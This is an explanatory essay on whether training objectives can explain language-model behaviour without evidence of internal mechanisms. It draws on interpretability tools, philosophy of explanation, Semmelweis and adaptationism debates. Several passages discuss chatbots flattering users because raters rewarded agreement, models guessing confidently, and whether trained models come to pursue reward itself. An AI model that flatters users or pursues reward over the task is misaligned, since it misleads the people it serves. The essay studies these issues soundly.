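# Does explaining a model's behaviour from its training objective require evidence of the learned internal mechanism?

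## Training objectives, learned mechanisms and the three claims that link them

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, an error researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and requested an answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

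We can try to explain why the model produced a date by looking at its training and testing or at its internal computations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, explains the incentive to guess through exam marks. A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" always scores zero. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declines to answer by default, but internal features for familiar names suppress this response. If those features become active for a name about which the network holds no facts, the model can invent an answer. The two explanations concern different models, so they do not yet explain the same event.

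The exam-mark answer is a training-based explanation. It refers to the objective, the data or the rewards, but not to how the trained network computes its output. People often give such explanations, for instance when they attribute a chatbot's flattery to users having rewarded it. The question is when such an explanation also needs evidence about the internal mechanism that training produced.

### How training shapes a network

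A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training objective, the quantity that training pushes the network to improve, is at first the probability of the token that actually comes next. In practice developers minimise a penalty known as the cross-entropy loss:

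$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, N for the number of tokens in the training text, and P for the probability that the network assigns to token *i* given the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) uses the example of "To be or not to", followed by "be". A network that assigns "be" a probability of 0.8 receives a penalty of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so two networks that both assign "be" 0.8 receive the same penalty, even if one has stored the line from *Hamlet* and the other has computed the answer from more general regularities of English.

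The weights start at random values. For each one, an algorithm works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here η is the step size, and ∇L collects each weight's effect on the loss. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that training repeats the prediction task trillions of times and that researchers have no idea how to choose good weights in advance.

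No term in the update rule specifies a grammar, a fact or a procedure. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", because the subject is "keys". A network could choose the right verb in many sentences either by finding the subject or by matching the verb to the nearest noun. If every sentence in the training text put subject and verb side by side, both rules would have the same loss. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the same objective and data fit several different mechanisms.

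The outcome is still not arbitrary. Millière and Buckner report an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues close to the case just imagined, in which every verb in the training text was next to its subject. The trained models still chose the right verb when many words separated it from its subject. Both rules would have given the same loss on the training sentences, so something else led the models to learn one rather than the other, presumably the network's architecture and the path gradient descent takes through the possible weights. A full account of what training does to a network therefore includes more than the objective.

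Next-token prediction on a huge corpus, the stage called pretraining, yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then continue the training. They first fine-tune the model on curated pairs of prompts and good responses, which again rewards the network for giving high probability to the desired text. After that they commonly use human rankings of responses. In the reinforcement-learning version of this step, the model generates a response *y* to a prompt *x*, a scoring procedure assigns it a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and the updates make high-scoring responses more probable. In its simplest form the objective is the average reward:

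$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The objective is distinct from the training signal, which is the objective as applied to particular data, ratings or rewards, and is what changes the weights in practice. Developers may want reward to track helpfulness, but if the people who rank the responses prefer those that agree with them, the signal favours agreement.

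### Mechanisms, representations and the tools that find them

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is an organised system of parts whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. Millière and Buckner explain that in a trained network, the phenomenon is a behaviour on some task, and the mechanism is usually a subset of the network, often called a circuit, that causes that behaviour.

An internal representation is a pattern of activity in the network (an "activation pattern") that carries information about something, which later computation uses. For example, a pattern can vary reliably with whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but it represents grammatical number only if the network also relies on it to pick the verb.

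Millière and Buckner note that a genuine representation can be wrong, and that calling an internal state wrong requires some account of what it is supposed to track. Theories of representation usually base that account on a history of selection, which for a language model means its training. So even if explanations from training need evidence about representations, on such theories claims about representations already depend on facts about training.

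Researchers who study mechanisms use a handful of tools that recur throughout the debate.

- A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property, such as singular or plural, off a network's activations. It tests whether the information is present, and leaves open whether the network uses it.
- Ablation removes or silences an internal component to see what changes. Millière and Buckner cite work in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at verb agreement, which is evidence of use.
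- Activation patching records activations while a model processes one prompt and inserts them into its processing of another. If the output shifts towards what the original prompt would have produced, the patched activations carry something that affects the answer.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, for example one associated with refusal, in order to change behaviour.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. Single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, and the extracted features are often easier to interpret.

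Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that both examines a network's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. A probe alone does not meet that standard. Interventions have weaknesses too, because other components sometimes take over the function of a component that researchers have switched off.

### Three claims that a training-based explanation may make

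People use sentences like "It guesses because tests reward guessing" to make at least three different claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. No established taxonomy divides them this way, so the names below are working labels for this question.

An **origin claim** states that a given training signal caused a behaviour. OpenAI makes one when it attributes hallucination to training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing. The natural test is to retrain the model with only that signal changed and compare the results. This is usually too expensive for a large model, so researchers also use training-data attribution methods, which estimate which training examples contributed to an output. Barez and colleagues note that these methods trace the behaviour to the data without describing the internal computation. Serious evidence can therefore support an origin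 claim before anyone has identified a circuit.

OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A public leaderboard does not change a model's weights, but it gives developers a reason to build models that guess, and their choices about data and rewards then change the weights. Saying that models hallucinate because leaderboards reward guessing leaves out the developers' role, and evidence that leaderboards favour guessing supports only the first step in the causal chain.

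A **prediction claim** is that, because of its training, a model will behave in a given way in untested conditions. Kalai and colleagues provide an unusually exact example. If 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, they expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They assume only that the model is fitted to the distribution of the text and that the facts follow no learnable pattern, so their argument does not depend on next-word prediction or on the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. Researchers can test the prediction by counting wrong answers.

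Most predictions from training are not supported by a theorem. For example, predicting that a model which guesses on trivia tests will also guess when a nurse asks about a dose assumes that whatever produces the guesses on the tests also operates in the conversation with the nurse. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour on the available inputs may compute it in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through a brittle shortcut. Further behavioural tests, in this case on medical questions, might settle whether the prediction holds. Evidence of the mechanism is more useful where such tests are impossible or too dangerous.

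A **debunking claim** is the claim that training accounts for a behaviour, so there is no need to suppose a belief, a goal or an experience behind it. In the birthday example, the claim would be that the model only produces likely text, so it makes no sense to ask whether it believed the date or was bluffing.

Millière and Buckner call a common version of this reasoning the redescription fallacy: the inference that because pretraining minimises next-token error, language models only predict tokens and therefore cannot reason. They argue that this ignores later training, which optimises models for other functions, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, grants that "pattern matching" is a defensible description of the objective, but argues that it describes only the pressure that produced the system,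 not the system itself. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that findings about models' internals make the picture of mere imitation increasingly untenable, but that these findings count only within a theory of what understanding is.

Debunking is still sometimes reasonable. Millière and Buckner remark that plausible chess moves are not very mysterious in a model whose training data include thousands of chess games. But it is harder to tell from the data how much this kind of explanation covers. In one study they describe, researchers trained a small transformer only on move transcripts of the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations, and when researchers flipped a square in that internal pattern, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Later work suggested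 that the network relied on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent procedure for tracking the board. Researchers could not have inferred either finding from the transcripts alone.

Whether a debunking claim always needs such evidence depends on what one takes beliefs and goals to be. Some philosophers hold that coherent, goal-directed behaviour is enough to justify ascribing them. On this view, a circuit diagram does little to resolve the dispute with the debunker, which is about behaviour and its best explanation. Anyone who thinks a belief must be an internal state with a particular role has to check whether the model has that state.

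### Training among the other forms of explanation

Research on language models now uses several styles of explanation that do not obviously compete. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), draws on the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience to sort them along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies the scheme to research on in-context learning and grokking. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Grokking occurs when a network that has long since fitted its training examples improves, often suddenly, on new ones. The taxonomy is also meant to guide research by setting out what a more mature science of these models would require.

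The two answers to the birthday question differ on every axis, if one gives the names of the axes their natural reading.

| Axis | Answer from training | Answer from inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Level of organisation | The function that the model fits, and the answers that earn credit | Internal features and their effects on one another |
| Mode of analysis | Statistical learning theory and an argument from incentives | Circuit tracing |
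| Temporal scope | The history that produced the weights | The processing of a prompt by the finished model |
| Scope of generalisation | Any model fitted to data of this kind | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) divides the levels of organisation more finely, using a scheme from cognitive science. Researchers can study how a system's function shapes it, what solution it seems to have found, or how its weights and units implement that solution. Training-based explanations mostly address function. Disputes are often about the middle level, the solution, which careful behavioural experiments can partly reveal without examining the network's internals.

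The table pairs training with history and mechanism with the finished model, but other combinations are possible. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott discusses the science of training dynamics, which studies models during training as well as at the end. This research can track an internal component as it forms and relate its appearance to particular data, giving an explanation that is both historical and mechanistic.

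The trade-off between the two answers in the table is clearest in their scope. The statistical argument covers every base model fitted to birthdays that mostly appear once, but it cannot identify the names for which a given model will invent a date. A circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku might help identify those names for that model, but it does not show what happened inside DeepSeek-V3 when it produced 3 July.

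## Arguments that a training-based explanation needs the mechanism

Defenders can accept that training-based explanations leave out detail about individual models, but critics also raise stronger objections. Some argue that these explanations only restate the behaviour, or that they would fit any behaviour. Others argue that people use training to attribute the wrong goal to a model, or that they invent a training pressure to explain behaviour they have already seen. Most of these objections count against debunking claims and some prediction claims, but only the one about invented pressures counts much against origin claims.

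### Redescription

In the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the phrase "it only predicts the next token" to a description of a piano as a set of hammers that strike strings. The description is correct, but it does not follow that a piano cannot produce harmony. They make the same point about describing brains as collections of firing neurons. The second part builds this into an argument about explanation.

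1. Whether a model reasons is a question about the causal mechanism that produces its answers.
2. "It predicts the next token" describes what the model does and leaves out the parts and interactions by which it does it.
3. Therefore the phrase cannot settle whether the model reasons.

One could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous function. In their view, even this complete mathematical description would be useless for explaining why the model behaved as it did in a particular context.

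Not everyone accepts that reasoning depends on a system's internal mechanism. A standard argument that it does uses Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981. Blockhead converses as well as an adult human, but it looks up every reply in a vast table that its programmers wrote in advance. Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead would not be intelligent, which suggests that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies. The rival view, that coherent behaviour is enough, would not help someone who cites a model's training to deny that it reasons, because the model's behaviour would then settle the question and its training would be irrelevant.

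"Next-token prediction" can describe what the finished model does each time it runs, which only restates the behaviour, or how developers trained the model, which is a cause of the behaviour. The claim that it leaves out the causes is therefore true only of the first use. Millière and Buckner rely on interventionism, the view that X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. By that standard the training signal is a cause of behaviour, since a developer who changes the data or the ratings can get a model that behaves differently. It still counts as a cause even though it is indirect, affecting behaviour only through the trained network, so that changing the training history while holding the weights fixed would change nothing.

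An origin claim therefore withstands the objection that it is mere redescription, but a debunking claim needs further evidence. According to Millière and Buckner, that evidence must show that a system of the sort described is inherently unable to have the capacity in question. A proof that a network of a certain size cannot carry out some computation might qualify, but it would concern the architecture and would not depend on the training objective.

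### The task and the means

Beckmann and Queloz doubt that we can infer the missing mechanism from the objective, because we can learn little from the objective about how a model performs its task. For example, the two rules for choosing a verb had the same loss on the training sentences.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but they might equally fit the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Budding calls this mere conformity to a rule and holds that it does not causally explain the answers, because networks with very different internal processing can conform to the same rule. She also describes a real vision model that labelled pictures of horses correctly by detecting a watermark present on every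 horse picture in the training set. Ordinary testing did not expose the problem because the test pictures came from the same dataset.

The training objective also doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examines arguments that language models cannot have beliefs even in principle. The abstract of the published version calls these arguments misguided and treats the question as empirical. For example, a model that learned to predict text might keep track of which statements are true because this helps it predict what people will write, or it might predict text without doing so.

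Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments suggest how hard it can be to find out. They trained probes to detect whether a statement is true, and a probe on the last layer correctly classified 83% of a set of scientific statements. On negated versions of such statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), a probe trained without negations was right only 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and negated sentences about companies to the training data raised this only to 53%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in general.

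Researchers can also tell two procedures apart without internal evidence if there are inputs on which the procedures would give different answers. Budding accepts that new pictures could separate the two rules for cats and dogs, and a picture of a horse without a watermark could have exposed the vision model's reliance on watermarks. For her, an internal account also lets researchers predict what happens when someone alters the network. She cites work in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then also stated that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

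If every procedure that does well on the training objective shares a weakness, we can predict that weakness without knowing which procedure the model learned. Kelly likens describing a model by its objective to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", but he grants that some patterns follow directly from the objective, such as preferring probable continuations to accurate ones and performing poorly on rare tasks. The argument from task and means is therefore strong against a prediction claim only where the candidate procedures would behave differently. It is stronger against debunking claims, which usually depend on the model having learned a crude procedure.

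Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, offer two further arguments, which support the need for a mechanism less than they may seem to. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so they argue that next-token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model is good at naming the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They are right about the objective, but the obvious explanation is that one model learned from text about baseball and the other from text about baking, which is still a training-based explanation.

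Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue from function. They think that language models resemble Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers developed it as one, with added colours and moulds. Developers similarly train language models further to answer questions and give advice. WD-40, by contrast, is still a product for displacing water, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers do not seem to have reworked it for that use. This argument is a good reason to reject the word "just" in "just next-token predictors". But it appeals to training history, so someone who accepts it will cite more of a model's training and need not cite any of its mechanism.

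### Explanations that fit any output

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sorts debunking claims in two ways. A debunker can argue that a mental state is superfluous because something else already explains the behaviour, or that some fact about the model rules the mental state out. Either argument can rest on how developers trained the model or on how the finished model works, and the paper gives examples of all four combinations.

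| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training-based explanation | A model's reports of conscious experience do not show that it is conscious, because it learned to predict text that includes such reports. | Coherent text does not show understanding, because the model learned to predict words and never had to work out what other speakers meant. |
| Mechanistic or functional explanation | Apparent assertions do not show belief, because successful next-token prediction fully explains them. | Avoiding "pain" penalties in a game does not show pain, because matrix multiplication is a disembodied process and pain requires a body. |

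Exclusion arguments depend on contested premises about what a mental state requires. Cognitive scientists still disagree, for example, about whether consciousness requires a body. The claim that models never had to work out what people mean is also doubtful. Developers often fine-tune models with a reward that estimates human preferences, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues find it plausible that models learn to represent human mental states in the process.

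A superfluity argument must meet two conditions to work. The first, Competition, is that accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the mentalistic one, which cites a mental state or capacity. The second, Better Explanation, is that the debunking explanation is better, for instance because it assumes less.

A model trained only to predict the next token may still do arithmetic. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic task, and one way to get good at such tasks, over many different sums, is to learn to add. A debunker might argue from the training objective that a model which answers "4" is not doing arithmetic. This argument fails on Competition, because the training explanation and the claim that the model can add may both be true, and there is then no need to ask which is better.

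The model may still have memorised the answer instead of adding the numbers, since the sum appears in many documents. These two explanations do compete, but both are claims about how the model got the answer. To support memorisation, the debunker would need evidence beyond the training objective, such as the model's performance on sums missing from its training data.

Reports of conscious experience differ from arithmetic. When a model writes that it feels joy, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues grant that its training on first-person descriptions of feelings plausibly gives a complete explanation of the report, one that competes with the explanation that the model is conscious. The difference is presumably that a system must have some way of working out unfamiliar sums to answer them correctly, whereas it may be able to produce convincing descriptions of joy without feeling any. If the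 explanations do compete, the one from training also has an advantage on Better Explanation, because it accounts for the report without assuming an experience. A debunking claim about such a report can therefore be strong without any evidence about internal representations. It would show only that the report is not good evidence of consciousness, so the model might still be conscious.

Simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only when the two are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that explanations from next-token training are usually worse in some other way.

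1. An informative explanation of a behaviour lets us predict what else the system will and will not do.
2. Training to predict the next token on broad text is compatible with any output at all.
3. Therefore an explanation that cites only this training predicts nothing, and its simplicity does not make up for that.

Their example is the Sally-Anne task, a test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Millière and Buckner report that Kosinski found GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on false-belief tasks, and that Ullman then found that small changes to the stories made language models do much worse. A debunker may reply that the training explanation predicted this fragility. According to Grzankowski, Keeling and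 colleagues, the prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns. Next-token training is compatible with both that hypothesis and a general theory of mind, so we can't predict from the training objective alone whether performance will be fragile or robust.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) applies similar reasoning to behavioural research. It reports that models' confidence and the length of their explanations shifted systematically with a variable that the experiment manipulated. The paper answers the objection that models are only predicting tokens by pointing out that this description does not tell us in advance what such results will be. The finding is about how models react, and it holds whether or not the reaction involves any cognition.

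These arguments seem right about the bare phrase "trained to predict the next token", but they don't apply to explanations that cite more specific facts about training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a failure that next-token predictors can show even after training on many examples from the same distribution. Because the failure appeared in both the transformer and Mamba, a different architecture, the paper attributes it to next-token prediction rather than to the transformer. The birthday forecast by Kalai and colleagues also relies on specific facts about training.

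The mentalistic explanation's advantage is also smaller than it first appears. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues themselves warn against inferring from one failure that a model lacks a capacity. Models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", for example, because they may receive the word as chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. Such allowances are sensible, but anyone who makes them freely can reconcile "it has a theory of mind" with almost any pattern of errors. Either kind of explanation is informative only if its defender specifies what would count against it.

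### From reward to goal

People use training to attribute a mental state to a model as well as to deny that it has one. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we can't conclude a model wants reward just because developers rewarded a behaviour and the model became good at earning the reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. His example of a task is eating pizza. If an agent earned reward in training only by eating pizza, its choices would look the same whether it was pursuing the pizza or the reward.

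The mathematics of the training step shows why such an agent need not be after the reward. To raise the average reward *J* from the previous section, the simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, moves the weights in this direction:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \ln P_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

The term ∇ ln P is the direction to move the weights to make response *y* more probable, and the update scales it by the reward *r*. The network receives the prompt *x* but not *r*, which appears only in the training procedure. The argument is that the updates strengthen whatever computation led to rewarded responses, and that this computation can produce them without representing reward, so a model's success at earning reward does not show that it wants reward.

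The essay's title is stronger than this conclusion. The update rule does not prevent a network from coming to pursue reward. A model that had learned how its training works might choose responses for the score they would receive, and the updates would strengthen that computation too. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment. It is reasonable to call reward the target of an agent built to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

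Part of the confusion comes from the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which measures how well it has done. After training, a model still acts but no longer learns from the metric. Humans keep acting and learning at the same time, which may be why the two notions are easy to confuse. Reward is a success metric, and it may or may not also be the model's target state. A chatbot that flatters because users rewarded flattery might be seeking approval, or it might have learned only to agree with whatever opinion the user expressed.

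This objection matters for claims about what a model will do, because a model that optimises for reward will behave differently from one that optimises for completing the task when the two goals require different actions. It does not show that the missing evidence must come from inside the network. Turner defines a reward optimiser by its choices and notes that it need not represent reward explicitly. The natural test is to offer the model reward without the task, or the task without reward, and see what it does. Internal evidence would become more important if the model could recognise the choice as a test.

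### Just-so stories

Evolutionary biologists have long argued over similar explanations, and the comparison with training is fairly close. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that in a simple model of reinforcement learning, a successful response gains weight in proportion to its success, much as a fitter type makes up a growing share of a population.

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who explained every trait as an adaptation. Resting a dome on arches produces spandrels, the tapering spaces where the arches meet, as a by-product. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin complained that these colleagues neglected by-products, replaced each failed adaptive story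 with another, and accepted a story because it was plausible.

The equivalent complaint about AI is that it is easy to think of a training pressure that would have favoured a given behaviour, when the behaviour may instead be a by-product of the architecture or of something else the network learned. The plausibility of a training story is therefore only weak evidence that the pressure it cites was the cause. Models' trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" is a good candidate for such a by-product, or spandrel. The splitting of words into chunks explains the error more directly than a story in which raters preferred quick answers to careful ones.

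Ernst Mayr defended the biologists in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), arguing that scientists normally try a new hypothesis when an old one fails, and that biologists may attribute a trait to chance only after attempts to explain it by selection have failed. Psychologists later had a similar exchange about Bayesian models, which explain what people perceive or decide as near-optimal inference from evidence and prior expectations. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis objected that modellers can adjust the expectations and penalties they assume until the model fits the data, seldom check whether a non-Bayesian account would fit as well, and pay too little attention to mechanism. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues answered in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012) that the critics had misdescribed how researchers use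 these models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives.

This is the objection that threatens origin claims, but evidence about the mechanism is only one way to meet it. A just-so story lacks a test that it could fail. AI researchers can create such a test by retraining a small enough network with one reward changed, whereas biologists can rarely rerun evolution with one pressure removed. If a chatbot flatters just as much after training without the reward for flattery, that reward was not necessary for the behaviour. When retraining is too expensive, knowing how the model processes its input can help researchers choose between rival explanations, as in the "strawberry" example.

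### Safety and the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, base their case for studying mechanisms on what people need in order to use AI safely.

1. To use an AI system safely where the stakes are high, people must anticipate how it will respond to inputs that nobody has tested, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all.
2. To anticipate those responses, they need to know the system's functional organisation, meaning how its learned components work together to produce its behaviour.
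3. Therefore safety requires research that uncovers this organisation.

They regard this research as a necessary complement to testing. They think existing tools that highlight which features of an input influenced one decision are not enough, because such tools do not show how the system works as a whole.

Kästner and Crook's main case, which they present as a proof of principle, is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team traced a circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five layers, in which simple line detectors feed into units that detect lines and slight curves, and these feed into full curve detectors. To check their account, they built a replacement circuit with hand-set weights. It responded to images in much the same way as the original, which is strong evidence that they had understood how the network detects curves. But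 detecting curves is a small part of classifying images, and the argument requires an account of the whole system.

Kästner and Crook also discuss CLIP, a model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. Researchers then looked inside the network and found units that respond both to images and to written text, which made the error easy to explain and predict. An airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness would be dangerous.

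The internal finding may not have been necessary. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and pictures containing the word "phone" were probably often paired with text about phones. Someone who thought about the training data might have suspected that CLIP would read labels, and could have tested this by putting a paper label on an apple. So people don't always need to know a model's functional organisation to anticipate untested behaviour. More plausibly, knowing the components can suggest tests that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

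How much this matters for a prediction claim depends on how much harm a missed test could lead to. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot will flatter its users can try it on many conversations, and correct it later if the tests missed a few kinds of flattery. With a weapons scanner, a failure that the tests missed may cause serious harm before the operator can correct it.

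## Arguments that training can explain behaviour without the mechanism

Every explanation leaves out most of the causes of what it explains, so leaving out the mechanism is not in itself an objection to a training-based explanation. Defenders of such an explanation have to show that the mechanism would make no difference to the question being asked. Their arguments come from the philosophy of science, medicine, biology and cognitive science. Most of these arguments support origin claims well, and some also support predictions, but they do little to support debunking claims.

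### Interventions on training

Under the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, a reward for flattery is a cause of a model's flattery if removing the reward would reduce the flattery, whatever mechanism connects them in the network. Woodward also holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. An explanation that cites the reward meets this requirement because it shows the developer what to change to reduce the flattery.

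Woodward (2018), in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, gives a test for when we can replace many lower-level variables with a few upper-level ones. We fix the upper-level variables and vary the lower-level ones in ways consistent with those values. If the outcome stays the same, we can leave out the lower-level detail. For example, once we fix the temperature, volume and amount of a gas, the positions of individual molecules make no difference to the pressure.

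Woodward discusses different levels of one system, whereas training comes before the network it shapes, but a similar test is possible. A developer could keep the data and ratings fixed and vary only the random starting weights. If all the resulting networks flatter equally, the amount of flattery does not depend on which mechanism each one learned. If they differ, the ratings may still be a cause, but the flattery also depends on something the explanation omits. Even if the networks all flatter equally, the mechanism still matters to someone who wants to stop a finished model from flattering by editing its weights, because they have to know which ones to edit.

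Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that interventionism can identify the best level of explanation. She argues that it favours either explanations at too low a level or ones so general that they are almost empty. "Something in training favoured flattery" is almost empty, because it would be true of almost any flattering model. A defender of training-based explanations can avoid this problem by naming a signal that a developer could change and saying how the behaviour would change with it.

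### Evidence of causes in medicine

Interventionism is an account of what causes are, and it leaves open how much evidence we need before we accept a causal claim. Philosophers of medicine have debated this question at length. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson put forward the Russo-Williamson thesis in 2007. As Williamson (2019) states it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, a causal claim normally requires establishing both that the supposed cause and effect are appropriately correlated and that some underlying mechanism can account for the correlation.

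The thesis conflicts with evidence-based medicine, which normally ranks statistical trials above evidence of mechanisms. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues argue in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013) that the two kinds of evidence complement each other. Evidence of a mechanism linking two correlated things makes it less likely that a third factor causes both. A real mechanism may have no overall effect because another cancels it out, and a trial can reveal this.

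The work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor who joined Vienna's maternity hospital in 1846, is a useful test of the thesis. The hospital trained doctors and medical students in its first clinic and midwives in its second. According to the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth*, the first clinic had 98.4 maternal deaths per 1,000 births from 1840 through 1846, and the second had 36.2. Almost all the deaths were from childbed fever. The clinics admitted patients on alternate days, regardless of medical condition, so differences between their patients probably did not explain the gap in death rates.

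The doctors and students attended autopsies, but the midwives did not. Semmelweis concluded that corpse particles on the clinicians' hands were causing the extra deaths, and in 1847 he had the clinicians wash their hands in chlorine. *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on* reports that mortality then fell, and that it rose again when handwashing stopped after he left Vienna in 1850. This is strong evidence of a cause, because mortality changed both when handwashing began and when it stopped.

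Semmelweis did not know how the contamination killed. He thought of it as decaying matter, and biologists identified the bacteria responsible only later. But he did have some evidence that a mechanism led from dirty hands to fever. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* describes experiments in which he produced the disease in rabbits, although some escaped it and he could not explain why.

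Williamson's wording requires only evidence that some mechanism exists. Illari, in *Mechanistic evidence* (2011), argues that Russo and Williamson's original thesis was ambiguous because they had not settled which mechanism they wanted evidence of, or how much. If they meant that researchers must identify the mechanism in detail, then Semmelweis had not established his claim. That requirement seems too strict, given what happened when handwashing started and stopped.

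Howick (2011) rejects even the weaker requirement. In *Exposing the Vanities-and a Qualified Defense-of Mechanistic Reasoning*, he argues that we do not need to reason from mechanisms to establish causation when we have high-quality controlled studies. He also thinks that such reasoning has more problems than its supporters assume, though it can be useful where people overcome them. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, argues that a strong version of the thesis forces its defenders to deny a plausible counterexample, while a weaker one forces them to give up their favoured account of how causal claims explain.

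Evidence that some mechanism exists is easy to get for a neural network, because developers know that the ratings changed the weights and that the weights produce the answers. This does not show that ratings for agreement caused a model's flattery, which might have come from flattering text in the pretraining data. A controlled retraining run could show it, which should satisfy both Howick and anyone who holds the weaker version of the thesis. The two sides would still disagree about cases with no such experiment. Suppose companies that rely more on user ratings have more flattering models. The companies probably differ in other ways too, and evidence from inside the models could help rule out some of those differences as explanations for the flattery.

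People may also accept a cause without having a satisfying explanation. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) notes that expectant mothers in Vienna begged to be admitted to the second clinic. They seemed to accept that the first clinic was causing deaths, though nobody could yet tell them why. The paper suggests that a plausible mechanism was an important part of what was missing. The discovery about hands supplied one step of that mechanism, which was enough to prevent many deaths. Likewise, "the model flatters because of how the company trained it" becomes much more informative when someone identifies the ratings responsible, even if the circuit remains unknown.

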